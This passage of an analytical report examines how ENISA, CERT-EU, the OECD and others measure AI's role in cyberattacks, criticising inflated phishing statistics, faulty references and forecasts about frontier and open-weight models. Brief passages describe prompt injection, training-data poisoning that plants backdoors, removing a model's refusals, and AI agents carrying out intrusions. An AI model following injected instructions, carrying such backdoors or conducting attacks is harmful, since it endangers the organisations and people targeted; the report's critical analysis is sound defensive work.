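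Some of the cited cases fall outside the dataset's period or region. One footnote on deepfakes cites a CNN story about a fraud in Hong Kong, published in February 2024, five months before the reporting year began. Another, on AI-written malware, cites a SentinelOne article whose title leaves open whether the program is "scareware or a wake-up call". Such examples can illustrate what attackers are able to do, but they cannot show how often it happened in the EU between July 2024 and June 2025.

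Readers have nevertheless conflated the two kinds of evidence. For example, *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026), a brief from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, cites the 4,875 incidents "with a growing use of AI in malicious activities", as if the count had measured that growth.

Readers could also misread the 2025 edition's figures on vulnerabilities. Software makers and researchers disclosed 42,595 new vulnerabilities in the reporting year, 27% more than in the year before. AI tools that search code could have contributed to the rise, but Boutemeur and colleagues do not attribute the rise to these tools. They warn that the rules for creating catalogue entries inflate some totals. Entries for Linux, for instance, include ordinary bug fixes.

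A more useful list in the same edition names at least 115 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited against organisations in the EU. It includes a flaw in a D-Link router from 2015 and several flaws in Microsoft Office from 2017 and 2018. When organisations patch so slowly that attackers can still get in through an eight-year-old flaw, those attackers do not need an AI system to find new ones.

### The 80% phishing figure

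According to the executive summary of the 2025 edition, phishing campaigns that used AI "reportedly" made up more than 80% of the social engineering observed worldwide by early 2025. This figure has been repeated much more widely than the rest of the edition's material on AI. Social engineering is the manipulation of people into giving away access, money or information, and it includes phone calls, fake job interviews and social media messages as well as email.

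The AI section makes a narrower version of the claim, that "reportedly over 80%" of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent". The footnote cites a report by KnowBe4, a company that sells email security and staff training.

Cyber Daily's *AI powered phishing attacks rose sharply in the last six months* (2025) gives KnowBe4's exact result, that 82.6% of phishing emails contained AI-generated elements. KnowBe4 measured a feature of the messages, so an email could presumably count even if a model had written only one sentence of it and it went straight to a spam folder. It is also hard to tell whether a model helped write a short text.

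The figure changed as it moved from one text to the next.

| Where the figure appears | What the share is a share of | AI's part | Marked as second-hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4, as Cyber Daily reported it | Phishing emails | "AI-generated elements" | Original source |
| 2025 edition, AI section | Phishing emails identified from September 2024 to February 2025 | Used "to some extent" | Yes, "reportedly" |
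| 2025 edition, executive summary | All observed social engineering worldwide | "AI-supported" campaigns | Yes, "reportedly" |

KnowBe4's result for emails does not support the claim about all social engineering. If 82.6% of phishing emails used AI and no other social engineering did, emails would have to make up about 97% of all social engineering for the total to reach 80%. Calls with cloned voices could fill some of the gap, but the footnote gives no measurement of them. The error probably arose from condensing the section into a summary, which left out the qualifications that made the figure defensible.

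The only caveat left in the summary was the word "reportedly", and other publications soon dropped it. CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe* presents the number as a share of social engineering incidents globally. Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* states it as fact before quoting the more careful sentence from the AI section. The headline of ITPro's *Foreign states ramp up cyber attacks on EU* attributes "AI-driven phishing and DDoS campaigns" to foreign states, but KnowBe4 did not limit its figure to states, and Boutemeur and colleagues had traced the DDoS attacks overwhelmingly to hacktivists.

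KnowBe4's *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe* cites ENISA for the 80% figure, which originally came from KnowBe4. A reader who finds the claim on both sites might think a public agency has confirmed it, but both sites rely on the same measurement.

KnowBe4 has since published a higher figure. The Register's *Most phishing now uses AI, says KnowBe4* (2026) reports that nearly 86% of the phishing campaigns the company had detected over six months involved "some sort of use of AI". IT Security Guru's *86% of Phishing Attacks are AI Driven, KnowBe4 Research Finds* (2026) uses the stronger term "AI driven" in its headline. The Register's wording suggests that KnowBe4 switched from counting emails to counting campaigns, which can each include many emails. If so, the new figure may not be comparable with the earlier 82.6%.

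None of these figures measures uplift, because criminals may have switched to language models for messages they would have sent anyway. Cyber Daily reports that phishing emails increased by 17.3% between mid-September 2024 and mid-February 2025. An increase of that size could mean that AI has transformed phishing, but it fits at least as well with criminals using a new writing tool and otherwise working mostly as before. To detect uplift, researchers would need to know whether AI-written messages fooled more people, or cost so much less that criminals sent many more of them.

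In the 2025 edition, Boutemeur and colleagues attribute about 60% of entry cases to phishing. It would also be wrong to multiply this figure by the 80% and conclude that AI was behind nearly half of entry cases, because KnowBe4 counted emails from around the world and ENISA's analysts counted incidents in the EU. The analysts also included phone calls and malicious advertisements under phishing.

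Phishing's 60% share of entry cases also overstates the damage it did. The analysts could connect only 27% of phishing cases to an intrusion, compared with nearly 70% of cases in which attackers exploited a vulnerability. Out of every 100 entry cases, phishing led to about 16 known intrusions and exploited vulnerabilities led to about 15. AI's effect on finding and exploiting flaws may matter as much to European organisations as its effect on emails, though the email figure received most of the attention.

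### Faulty references

Heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* describes an investigation that the magazine Der Spiegel had made public. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, examined two ENISA reports published in October and November 2025 and found many broken links. In one of the reports, 26 of 492 footnotes (5.3%) were wrong. Such errors are serious for an AI section that relies on footnotes.

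Some of the dead links probably pointed to pages that had never existed, rather than pages that had moved. One supposed Microsoft address contained the name APT29, a Russian hacking group. Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard, so it was unlikely to have published a page under the other name. Language models make this kind of error when they fill in a plausible address. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said that checking would have taken "one click".

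ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and took responsibility for them. It told Der Spiegel that human errors had occurred and that staff had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". According to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency’s AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*, neither report had disclosed this use. ENISA's explanation shows why an AI tool was involved, but does not make clear how a minor revision could produce a new source.

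The October report is almost certainly the *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, which was published on 1 October and whose last footnote is number 492. The other is probably a study of threats to public administration, which ENISA dates to 6 November 2025. Version 1.2 of the Threat Landscape, the current one, ends with a log of two changes, dated December 2025 and January 2026, each described only as "References edited". The log does not show which references ENISA corrected or whether it checked the claims that depended on them.

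The errors do not affect the incident counts, which come from the dataset, but they weaken confidence in the parts of the report that summarise other people's findings, including the part on AI. The 80% figure has a real source, a KnowBe4 result that Cyber Daily reported in March 2025, more than six months before the ENISA report appeared. ENISA's summary claimed more than that source supports, which no link checker would have caught.

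In the 2026 edition, ENISA states that it used AI "in a limited capacity" to help collect and process data, that experts reviewed all the output, and that the report contains no AI-generated content. It adds that every reference was accessible at the time of publication. This disclosure is a clear improvement, but accessibility is a low standard because a page can open and still not support the sentence that cites it.

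### Why the headline figures do not show a trend

The two editions contain many of the same labels, and a reader who puts them side by side will see large changes.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| Incidents | 4,875 | 8,257 |
| DDoS attacks | 76.7% (about 3,740) | 51.3% (about 4,240) |
| Break-ins | 17.8% (about 870), as "intrusions" | 39.5% (about 3,260), as "unauthorised access" |
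| Phishing | About 60% of entry cases | 77.8%, apparently of social engineering |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 21.3% of entry cases | 60.4%, apparently of unauthorised access |

The incident total for the later edition comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*. The numbers in brackets are each share multiplied by the total. The implied number of DDoS attacks rose by about 13%, but their share fell by a third because ENISA recorded far more incidents of other kinds.

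Break-ins appear to have almost quadrupled. A change in how incidents were collected or classified is a more likely cause of much of the increase than a rise in attacks, because the two periods overlap by six months. The label also changed. The 2025 edition lists "unauthorised access" as a route of entry used by insiders, with a share of 0.8%, while the 2026 edition lists it as one of the two largest types of incident.

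CERT-EU, the security team of the EU institutions, has described how better data collection can increase the number of attacks recorded. Its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* puts cybercrime at 30% of the activity it observed against EU institutions and their surroundings. CERT-EU attributes the growth partly to a real trend and partly to its own expanded monitoring through automation and AI, and judges that the wider monitoring "likely accounts for the higher share". ENISA also used AI to help collect data for its 2026 edition. This could have raised the number of attacks it recorded in the same way, although ENISA has not given it as the reason for the increase.

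The phishing figures in the 2025 and 2026 editions have different denominators. In the 2025 edition, the shares of phishing, vulnerabilities, botnets, malicious applications and insiders add up to 100%, so they divide a single group of cases. That group cannot be the whole dataset of 4,875 incidents, because phishing's 60% share would then be more than 2,900 incidents, and only about 1,140 were not DDoS attacks. In the 2026 edition, phishing (77.8%) and exploited vulnerabilities (60.4%) add up to 138%, so they cannot be separate parts of one total. ENISA gives the first figure in a sentence about social engineering and the second in a sentence about unauthorised access, which suggests that each is a share of a different group.

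The vulnerability figures are the easiest to misuse in an argument about AI. The jump from 21.3% to 60.4% compares a share of all entry cases with a share of unauthorised access, and these would differ even if attackers had changed nothing. A real rise would be consistent with AI having made flaws much easier to find and exploit in 2025, but it could also come from a few badly flawed products, more criminals in the market or better reporting.

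Even figures within one edition can differ for this reason. Boutemeur and colleagues give the share of DDoS attacks as 76.7% in the overview and 81.4% in the chapter on sectors, which excludes incidents with no known sector. Both numbers may be correct, but anyone who compared one edition's overview with another's sector chapter would find a change even if none had happened.

The change of reporting period also makes the two editions harder to compare. ENISA's reporting year normally runs from July to June, but the switch to calendar years means both editions include the first half of 2025. If ENISA published the counts for those six months from both datasets, the differences would show how much of the apparent trend comes from how its analysts collected and classified the attacks.

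## The EU's assessments after the 2026 frontier models

ENISA's latest Threat Landscape report covers attacks up to December 2025. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities without human help. The company gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model for defence. EU bodies had to assess this capability with almost no incident data. CERT-EU published its view the same month, and ENISA followed in July. In November ENISA covered the subject again in a broader report on cybersecurity across the EU.

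### ENISA's note on frontier AI

ENISA published *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* on 7 July 2026. It describes the document as an initial set of recommendations for national authorities, policymakers, defenders and service providers facing "machine-speed threats". The document does not name Mythos, but one footnote links to Dutch government guidance on that model.

ENISA drafted the note in under seven weeks and incorporated comments from two networks on 29 May and 11 June. The CSIRTs Network links national incident response teams, and EU-CyCLONe links the national authorities that manage large cyber crises. People who deal with attacks therefore had a real chance to correct the note. However, their review added less independent evidence than it might seem, because ENISA supports several points by quoting the Dutch, Belgian and Irish cybersecurity authorities, whose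 countries belong to the same networks.

ENISA acknowledges that AI could improve security, but says the note will focus on "immediate and mid-term cybersecurity challenges". That focus is reasonable for a warning, but it means the note cannot be used to judge whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because ENISA did not set out to weigh the defenders' gains.

### From cheap discovery to slow repair

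ENISA argues that AI makes flaws cheaper to find, so people find them faster than many organisations can fix them. It calls this the "economic devaluation of discovery" and advises organisations to move staff from searching for flaws to ranking and repairing them.

According to ENISA, the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation has also fallen, from years to months and now, potentially, to hours or minutes. Attackers used to need time and skill to turn a published patch into an exploit, which gave defenders a "grace period" for repairs. The Dutch authority warned that AI agents also remove the advantage defenders had when they discovered a flaw privately.

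Approval by committee then becomes the bottleneck, a problem ENISA calls the "authority gap". For critical services, it suggests autonomous patching, in which software installs fixes without waiting for a person. ENISA weighs the risk that an automatic update breaks something against the "near-certainty of an AI-driven breach".

Whether to patch before testing depends on the likelihood and cost of a failed update and of a breach, which ENISA does not give. Suppose an untested update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of halting a factory's production at a cost of €1 million, an expected loss of €1,000. A week of testing would remove that risk, but a breach during the week would cost €10 million. If the chance of a breach is 1 in 100,000, waiting costs €100 on average and the factory should test first. If AI raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, waiting costs €10,000 on average and the factory should patch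 at once.

"Near-certainty" is also hard to reconcile with ENISA's advice to rank flaws using the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use each one. The ranking is useful only if attackers ignore most flaws. ENISA would presumably reply that low-risk flaws are no longer harmless, because attackers can chain several of them into a working exploit.

AI can both find flaws and write patches, but someone has to check that a patch does not introduce a new flaw. ENISA expects this checking to become another bottleneck, even if AI produces fewer false alarms.

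Old systems and small firms are in the weakest position. Makers eventually stop supporting old products, and AI makes it easier to analyse such software and find its flaws. ENISA heads this passage "Technical Debt as an Existential Risk", but says owners can still protect old systems by separating them from the rest of the network, monitoring them and replacing them in stages. Small firms lack the staff to patch quickly, and small software makers may be unable to afford the best AI testing tools. ENISA thinks these pressures may push smaller organisations towards cloud services, where the provider does more of the maintenance.

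Many open-source programs depend on a few maintainers, who also have to read the reports of flaws that strangers send. By early 2026, AI-written reports had begun to overwhelm some of them. HackerOne, a platform through which organisations pay people for finding flaws, paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty programme. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already closed a programme in January. ENISA calls it a coordinated disclosure programme, which would mean that curl had closed an organised route for reporting flaws, but CERT-EU calls it a bug bounty, which would mean only that curl had stopped paying for reports.

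At first, the main problem with AI-written vulnerability reports was their poor quality, because reviewers spent their time separating real flaws from repetitive or superficial claims. ENISA adds that industry contacts had since noticed a marked improvement. It doesn't count valid and invalid reports, so the size of the improvement is unknown. If the contacts are right, maintainers have a different and possibly harder problem, because they have to fix the flaws in good reports and can't simply reject them.

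ENISA says there are seven structural challenges but lists eight. One of them, finding flaws while developers are still writing the software, is really an opportunity. Another is the "inside-out" attack, in which an intruder enters through a trusted update or a compromised open-source component. ENISA treats this as separate from faster exploitation, and organisations would have to deal with it even if AI had not improved.

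### Where ENISA's numbers come from

The note contains some striking figures, but ENISA measured none of them itself.

| ENISA's claim | Its source | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can weaponise a flaw within 15 minutes of disclosure | A trade-press story | How fast some attackers may be |
| The median time from entry to data theft is 72 minutes | The same story | A case for faster detection, if the figure really is a median |
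| The gap between discovery and weaponisation is "approaching zero" | A website that compiles data on exploits | The direction of the trend |
| Attackers are likely to have exploits before fixes exist | Stakeholders' views and a security company's blog | What practitioners expect |
| One organisation went from about 80 CVEs in a quarter to about 500 a day | A private conversation with an industry representative | That one organisation found far more flaws with AI |
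| In 75% of breaches, existing logs should have revealed the intruder | A 2025 report by the security company Palo Alto Networks | That detection was weak before the 2026 models |

ENISA's argument depends most on the 15-minute figure. If attackers usually need only minutes, no committee can respond in time and autonomous patching becomes hard to avoid, whereas a delay of days would give an organisation time to call an emergency meeting. ENISA writes that attackers "can" act within 15 minutes, which does not establish how long they usually take. Three months earlier, CERT-EU had written that attackers weaponise flaws "within days".

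The 72 minutes start when an intruder gets in, so the figure concerns detection, not patching. It is also a median, and the fastest attacks in the same records would give a much lower number. ENISA cites a news story for the figure, so readers cannot tell which intrusions the investigators counted or how many involved AI.

The unnamed organisation's rise in CVEs is the most striking figure but also the least reliable. According to ENISA, the organisation recorded about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026, then about 500 a day once it used tools based on frontier AI. That daily rate would amount to more than 180,000 a year, whereas the Threat Landscape reports 42,595 vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide in the year to June 2025. The daily figure therefore probably reflects a short burst or unconfirmed possible flaws, rather than a sustained rate of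 new CVEs.

The starting point is also unclear. ENISA writes that about a hundred of the organisation's reports would traditionally receive a CVE number each year, but 80 in one quarter is already about three times that rate. Either the growth had begun before the new tools arrived or the figures count different things. Even if all the figures are correct, they come from an organisation using AI to find flaws reported to it or present in its own products. They support ENISA's point about the burden of repair, but they are not evidence that attackers found the same flaws.

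ENISA's strongest claim about capability is that frontier models can run entire attack campaigns autonomously, from scouting the target to stealing data. It gives no source for this, but the claim became much more plausible soon afterwards, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, also in July 2026.

The EU depends on other people's figures partly because Europe has little testing capacity of its own. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on the same day as ENISA's note, acknowledges that most leading organisations that test AI models before release are outside the EU. The Commission plans to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027. ENISA also recommends standard European tests on cyber ranges, including simulations of attacks that chain several flaws together.

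### The forecast about open-weight models

ENISA expects that open-weight models "may" reach the level of Mythos Preview within 9 to 12 months. The timing matters because nobody can restrict an open-weight model after its release, whereas Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview by controlling the servers it ran on.

ENISA does not identify who made this forecast. The sentence's only footnote follows a second claim, that existing models can produce comparable results when skilled security experts use them, and cites a blog post by AISLE, a company whose AI system searches for vulnerabilities. It is also unclear when the forecast period starts. The forecast would come due between January and April 2027 if the period began with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, or between April and July 2027 if it began with the note's publication. Either way, it had not come due by December 2026.

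Early evidence supports this. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. The Next Web reported that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Sebastian Raschka's December 2026 article *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* ranks K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on a general index of AI progress.

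A rise from 33% to 81% in one generation is fast enough to make ENISA's timetable credible, but it does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro equals Mythos Preview. To establish that, testers would have to give both models the same tasks, preferably including long attacks on a cyber range. Closed models are also improving, so an open-weight model could reach the April 2026 level and still be well behind the frontier.

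Moonshot tried to limit misuse by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the score from 90.5% to 81%. Most of the ability remained, presumably because hacking draws on general skill in programming and reasoning. Attackers could also train the public model further on the missing material. That would take more work than removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, which CERT-EU describes as a well-established procedure.

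In April, CERT-EU forecast more cautiously that the deepest skill in exploitation would remain an advantage of closed models for longer, while the broader class of capabilities would spread "on timescales that matter for defensive planning". This forecast is harder to check than ENISA's 9 to 12 months, but it usefully distinguishes the general ability to find flaws from the rarer ability to build difficult exploits. The European Commission also gave no date and wrote only that the gap was narrowing.

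CERT-EU also stated that Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, already performed about as well as closed frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33% on a later test, which suggests that this parity depended heavily on the choice of tasks. CERT-EU reports that open-weight models score over 90% on tests of knowledge about attacks, but these tests are easier than carrying out an attack.

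ENISA's claim about skilled experts may matter sooner than its forecast. If these experts can already get comparable results from existing models, states and well-organised gangs do not need to wait for a better open-weight release. Such a release would mainly change what less skilled attackers can do.

### CERT-EU's report and its post on vulnerability discovery

CERT-EU responds when attackers get into the EU institutions' systems, so its threat report for 2025, dated 8 April 2026, rests partly on direct observation. CERT-EU recorded at least 174 groups or individuals acting maliciously against EU institutions or the organisations and software around them, up from 110 in 2024. It said part of the increase came from better monitoring.

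The section on AI gives two main examples. In the first, a group linked to China sent deceptive emails in five languages. Analysts inferred from the pace and variety of the campaigns, and from their "incoherent decision-making", that the group had probably used language models. Such clues reveal careless use of AI, so it would be harder to detect AI use by a group that edited its messages and planned its campaigns properly.

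The second example is an AI agent that another China-linked group directed against 30 organisations in September 2025. According to CERT-EU, it achieved "autonomous intrusion in a small number of cases", but the footnote leads to a Google page about telephone scams. The details match the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. If it is the same campaign, "autonomous" is too strong, because people still stepped in at critical decision points.

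CERT-EU handled nine significant incidents in 2025, and in seven of them the attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability. Two of the seven involved flaws for which no fix existed at the time. Phishing was common but, judging by the number of attempts, rarely successful. Most of the known use of AI was in deception, but these cases suggest that a model very good at finding and exploiting software flaws could do more damage.

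The number of incidents fell from 15 in 2024 to nine. CERT-EU did not know why, and it declined to treat the fall as a sign of weaker threats or better defences. It was similarly cautious about the figures that rose. Readers therefore cannot use the count to judge whether AI has helped attackers or defenders.

Only one of the report's five forecasts for 2026 was about AI, which it predicted would "very likely" continue to make deception more convincing and easier to carry out on a large scale. None concerned the use of AI to find vulnerabilities. Within weeks, CERT-EU described recent developments in a post as an "inflection point in the economics of vulnerability discovery".

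Much of the post's evidence comes from AI and security companies. Academic researchers found that the best AI agents could exploit 13% of the flaws in CVE-Bench, a test based on serious real vulnerabilities. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported 90% for one of its models. The improvement is surely large, though a company testing its own product may have used better tools and instructions than the researchers.

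XBOW, an automated system for testing security, reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking in the first half of 2025 with nearly 1,060 reports. The organisations that received them had confirmed and resolved 130, or about 12%. Some of the rest may have been waiting for review, but the number of submissions is a poor measure of useful discoveries.

The criminal group FunkSec is the closest example to real-world evidence that AI helps attackers with little skill. It was briefly the world's most prolific ransomware group, and the security firm Check Point judged that AI had generated much of its software. CERT-EU does not report how much money the group made or how much harm it did to its victims, and nobody knows what it would have achieved without AI.

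CERT-EU also ran an experiment before Mythos. It built a system of AI agents from publicly available models, gave each agent a type of flaw to look for and let them share what they learned. The system found real, exploitable flaws in the kind of software organisations use, and it wrote a patch for each confirmed one. CERT-EU reported the flaws to the maintainers. The experiment is valuable first-hand evidence for ENISA's claim about experts with existing models. The evidence would be stronger if CERT-EU had published the number of flaws and false alarms, and the hours of expert work involved.

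CERT-EU cites Google's figure of minus seven days for the mean time to exploit, which means that exploitation began on average a week before a patch was released. It compares this with 63 days in 2018, before language models could have contributed. CERT-EU concludes that attackers now "typically" act before a patch exists, but a mean cannot show this, because a few very early attacks could pull it below zero.

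Unlike ENISA in its note, CERT-EU compares attackers with defenders. It argues that attackers have the easier task for now because they can ignore a model's mistakes, while defenders must check every finding and get a correct fix through a patch cycle that typically takes 30 to 60 days. CERT-EU expects defenders to benefit in the long run, because each flaw they find and fix is "a door permanently closed".

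This is close to the temporary advantage for attackers that the *International AI Safety Report* described in January 2025. The optimistic half holds only if developers add new flaws more slowly than they remove old ones, and customers install the fixes. ENISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities includes a router flaw from 2015, which shows that some flaws remain exploitable for a decade.

### ENISA's November 2026 report

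ENISA reports on the state of cybersecurity in the EU every two years. The second edition, published on 10 November 2026, rates the cyber threat to the EU as "substantial". According to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026), ENISA defines this rating to mean that attackers may target organisations directly or break in through recently discovered flaws, and that serious disruption of important services and EU institutions is a realistic possibility.

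The first edition had given the same rating for July 2023 to June 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Launches First State of EU Cybersecurity Report*. AI models improved greatly between the two editions. The rating probably stayed the same because the category is too broad to show the effect of that improvement. An organisation can be at risk from recently discovered flaws whether attackers need two months or two hours to exploit them. The models may instead have had little effect on the overall threat.

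The report's other headline figure is an average score of 71.53 out of 100 on the EU Cybersecurity Index. ENISA's *The EU-Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2025) explains that the agency developed the index with the member states to describe how well prepared they are. The score covers maturity, capabilities and resources. It does not measure the share of attacks that Europe stops or how quickly an organisation can install an urgent patch. The average for putting national policies into practice was lower, at 66.72, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'ye yönelik siber tehdit seviyesi yüksek kalmaya devam ediyor*. Magenta's *ENISA* (2026) reports that member states also still differ in how well they prepare for and respond to incidents.

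Anadolu Ajansı reports that ENISA calls AI a multiplier for both attack and defence, and finds that advances in AI models speed up the discovery and exploitation of flaws. *AI developments and geopolitical tensions are increasing cyber threats in the EU* (Kitson, 2026) lists mostly familiar uses of AI, such as creating convincing phishing messages, faked audio and video, malicious software and fraudulent websites. Politically motivated activists still carried out most attacks, generally with little damage.

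If AI is a multiplier for both attackers and defenders, its effect on the balance between them depends on which tasks it speeds up. ENISA's July note describes the same situation as the invented case at the start, in which defenders lost the race because they patched too slowly. The Euronews headline *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026) covers only the attackers' side, but the summary below it also mentions opportunities for defence.

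### Why ENISA's publications sound so different

The September 2026 Threat Landscape and the July note differ sharply on AI, although the same agency wrote both. The Threat Landscape describes AI as one of several tools that attackers continued to adopt, while the July note says it threatens to make ordinary patching obsolete.

Much of the difference comes from timing. The attacks in the Threat Landscape all took place before Mythos Preview appeared, so its calmer tone does not contradict the other document, even though ENISA published the Threat Landscape later. CERT-EU's tone changed similarly within a month, when it went from discussing the previous year's attacks to discussing the models that had just appeared.

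The publications also have different purposes. An incident report should include only what investigators can support. A warning has to come before the harm, so it rests on weaker evidence and gives more attention to bad outcomes. ENISA's decision to concentrate on challenges in the July note increased its emphasis on them. The November report also had to cover laws, skills and national preparedness, so AI was only one of its many subjects.

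The calm tone of the incident reports is weak evidence against the warning, because ENISA's categories do not record whether attackers used AI. The incident data may also get worse when they are most needed. ENISA fears that new reporting duties and faster attacks will produce more reports than national authorities can handle. *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that there are already problems.

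Policymakers do not always distinguish between the two kinds of publication. The European Commission states in its action plan that AI has become "a defining element of the threat landscape". This is its strongest statement about the threat, and it comes from ENISA's 2025 Threat Landscape, which recorded past incidents without measuring AI's share in them. ENISA has since dropped the phrase. The Commission cites CERT-EU's post for the claim that AI can already strengthen Europe's defences.

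ENISA could test part of the July note in its next Threat Landscape, if that report covers 2026. For each exploited flaw, it could publish the dates of disclosure, of the patch and of the first known attack in the EU. Those dates would show whether European organisations usually have minutes, days or weeks to respond, though not whether the attackers had used AI.

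## The OECD, the World Economic Forum and the United Nations

Unlike ENISA and CERT-EU, which have records of attacks, the OECD and the World Economic Forum rely mostly on surveys, business statistics and news articles. These show what experts and executives worry about and which firms use AI to protect themselves, but very little about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

### The OECD's ranking of future risks

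In November 2024 the OECD published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, a report on ten priority risks, ten benefits and ten policies. The report's abstract lists increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks first among the risks. So does *AI's potential futures*, a post on the OECD's website, which gives convincing phishing scams and the search for flaws in energy grids as examples.

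The ranking came from the work of an expert group that the OECD announced in July 2023. One of its three chairs was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to a summary of the group's second meeting (OECD, 2024), staff and members drew up 131 items, of which 43 were risks and the rest were benefits or solutions, and the members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability. The importance score reflected how much governments should focus on the item, given the size and probability of its effects. An 8 placed it among the most important issues for governments. The actionability score reflected how much a group of like-minded countries could do about it. Staff also calculated how much the experts disagreed about each item.

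By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members and the list of risks had shrunk to 38, according to a later OECD (2024) summary. The OECD was then preparing a report on the ten most important risks. The OECD does not state in the abstract or the post that these ten are listed in order of score, so cyberattacks may come first without having scored highest.

Even a top score would be hard to interpret, because importance combines probability with severity. An expert who expects frequent attacks that do moderate damage could give cyberattacks an 8, and so could one who fears a single unlikely attack on a power grid. Some members also thought that people favour risks they already understand. This may have raised the score for cyberattacks, which are among the most familiar risks on any such list. Respondents also rated how much attention a risk deserved, not whether defenders would gain as much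 from AI as attackers.

The OECD planned an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind in which experts would estimate the probability of particular AI developments. The OECD would then compare their answers with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record in this kind of forecasting. It described the exercise as experimental.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts that was not an OECD project, reports probabilities, which are more specific than importance scores. The experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from "weapons & cyberattacks" above 10%, even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps to reduce it. Because the category combines cyberattacks with weapons, the result doesn't show how much of that estimate comes from fear of weapons such as an engineered virus.

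### The OECD's more recent publications

The OECD's website has since carried two posts that deal more directly with AI and security. Both have disclaimers that the views are the authors' own.

*Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a 2026 post, is mainly about attacks on AI systems. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an AI assistant asked to summarise the page follows them. The post also covers the poisoning of training data, and cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. These weaknesses would exist even if no attacker used AI. The post only calls for research on AI as a tool for attackers. It recommends that countries work through the G7 and the OECD on shared tests, and assess how frontier models might speed up the discovery of flaws.

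Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé come closer to a judgement in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, dated 4 December 2026. They write that we may know AI can help with certain cyber tasks but be unable to estimate how much it will increase the frequency or severity of attacks. They conclude that governments should reduce vulnerabilities and limit how far harm can spread, which would be worthwhile under almost any forecast. Their account of the missing evidence should not be counted as an independent finding, because it relies on the *International AI Safety Report*, and the OECD has a seat on that report's advisory panel.

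The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, by Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026), presents a survey of small and medium-sized businesses. In its summary of the findings, Inc. Arabia reports that AI-enabled phishing made up more than 80% of social engineering worldwide by early 2025. This is almost word for word the sentence from ENISA's 2025 executive summary that overstated KnowBe4's result for emails. It is unclear whether the OECD or Inc. Arabia removed ENISA's qualifier "reportedly".

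Inc. Arabia also reports that 22% of the surveyed firms had experienced a security breach. Policymakers can use this self-reported figure to gauge roughly how exposed small businesses are, but not to determine how many of the breaches involved AI.

### How the AI incidents monitor works

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a public website that turns news coverage into short entries about harm from AI. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD argues that policymakers can write better rules if they understand what types of incidents occur and how often.

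The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm must be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not done so.

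The definition of an incident is broad when applied to cyberattacks. If a criminal uses a chatbot to correct the grammar of a phishing email and the email leads to a theft, the theft could qualify, even if the uncorrected email would have worked. An entry does not require evidence that AI made a difference, so the monitor cannot measure how much AI helps attackers.

Software does the collecting and sorting. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and tags the groups that concern AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then filters out events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.

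The models next classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label among them. If GPT-4o first labelled an event an incident but two of the event's three articles are then labelled hazards, the event becomes a hazard. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary from three articles, chosen partly by the news outlets' ranking. It also fills in details such as the type of harm and the country. Finally, the software looks for similar entries already on the site, and o3-mini decides whether to merge them.

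This was the procedure in September 2025. The OECD has probably changed it since, because the explanations in 2026 entries refer to categories, such as "Beneficial Use", that are not in the description. The description does not mention anyone checking entries before they appear.

Each OECD entry carries a notice that its information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries, and the summaries are labelled "AI generated". The OECD also states that it does not independently verify the claims in the news articles.

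The number of incidents and hazards the monitor detects is uncertain because the OECD gives two different figures. In one place it writes that about 1,000 AI-related events a day yield around 10 incidents or hazards, and in another that the monitor detects 30 a day on average. Those rates would produce about 3,650 and 11,000 entries a year. The OECD also switched from older machine learning techniques to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying the earlier entries, so anyone plotting entries over time would need to know how far that work has got.

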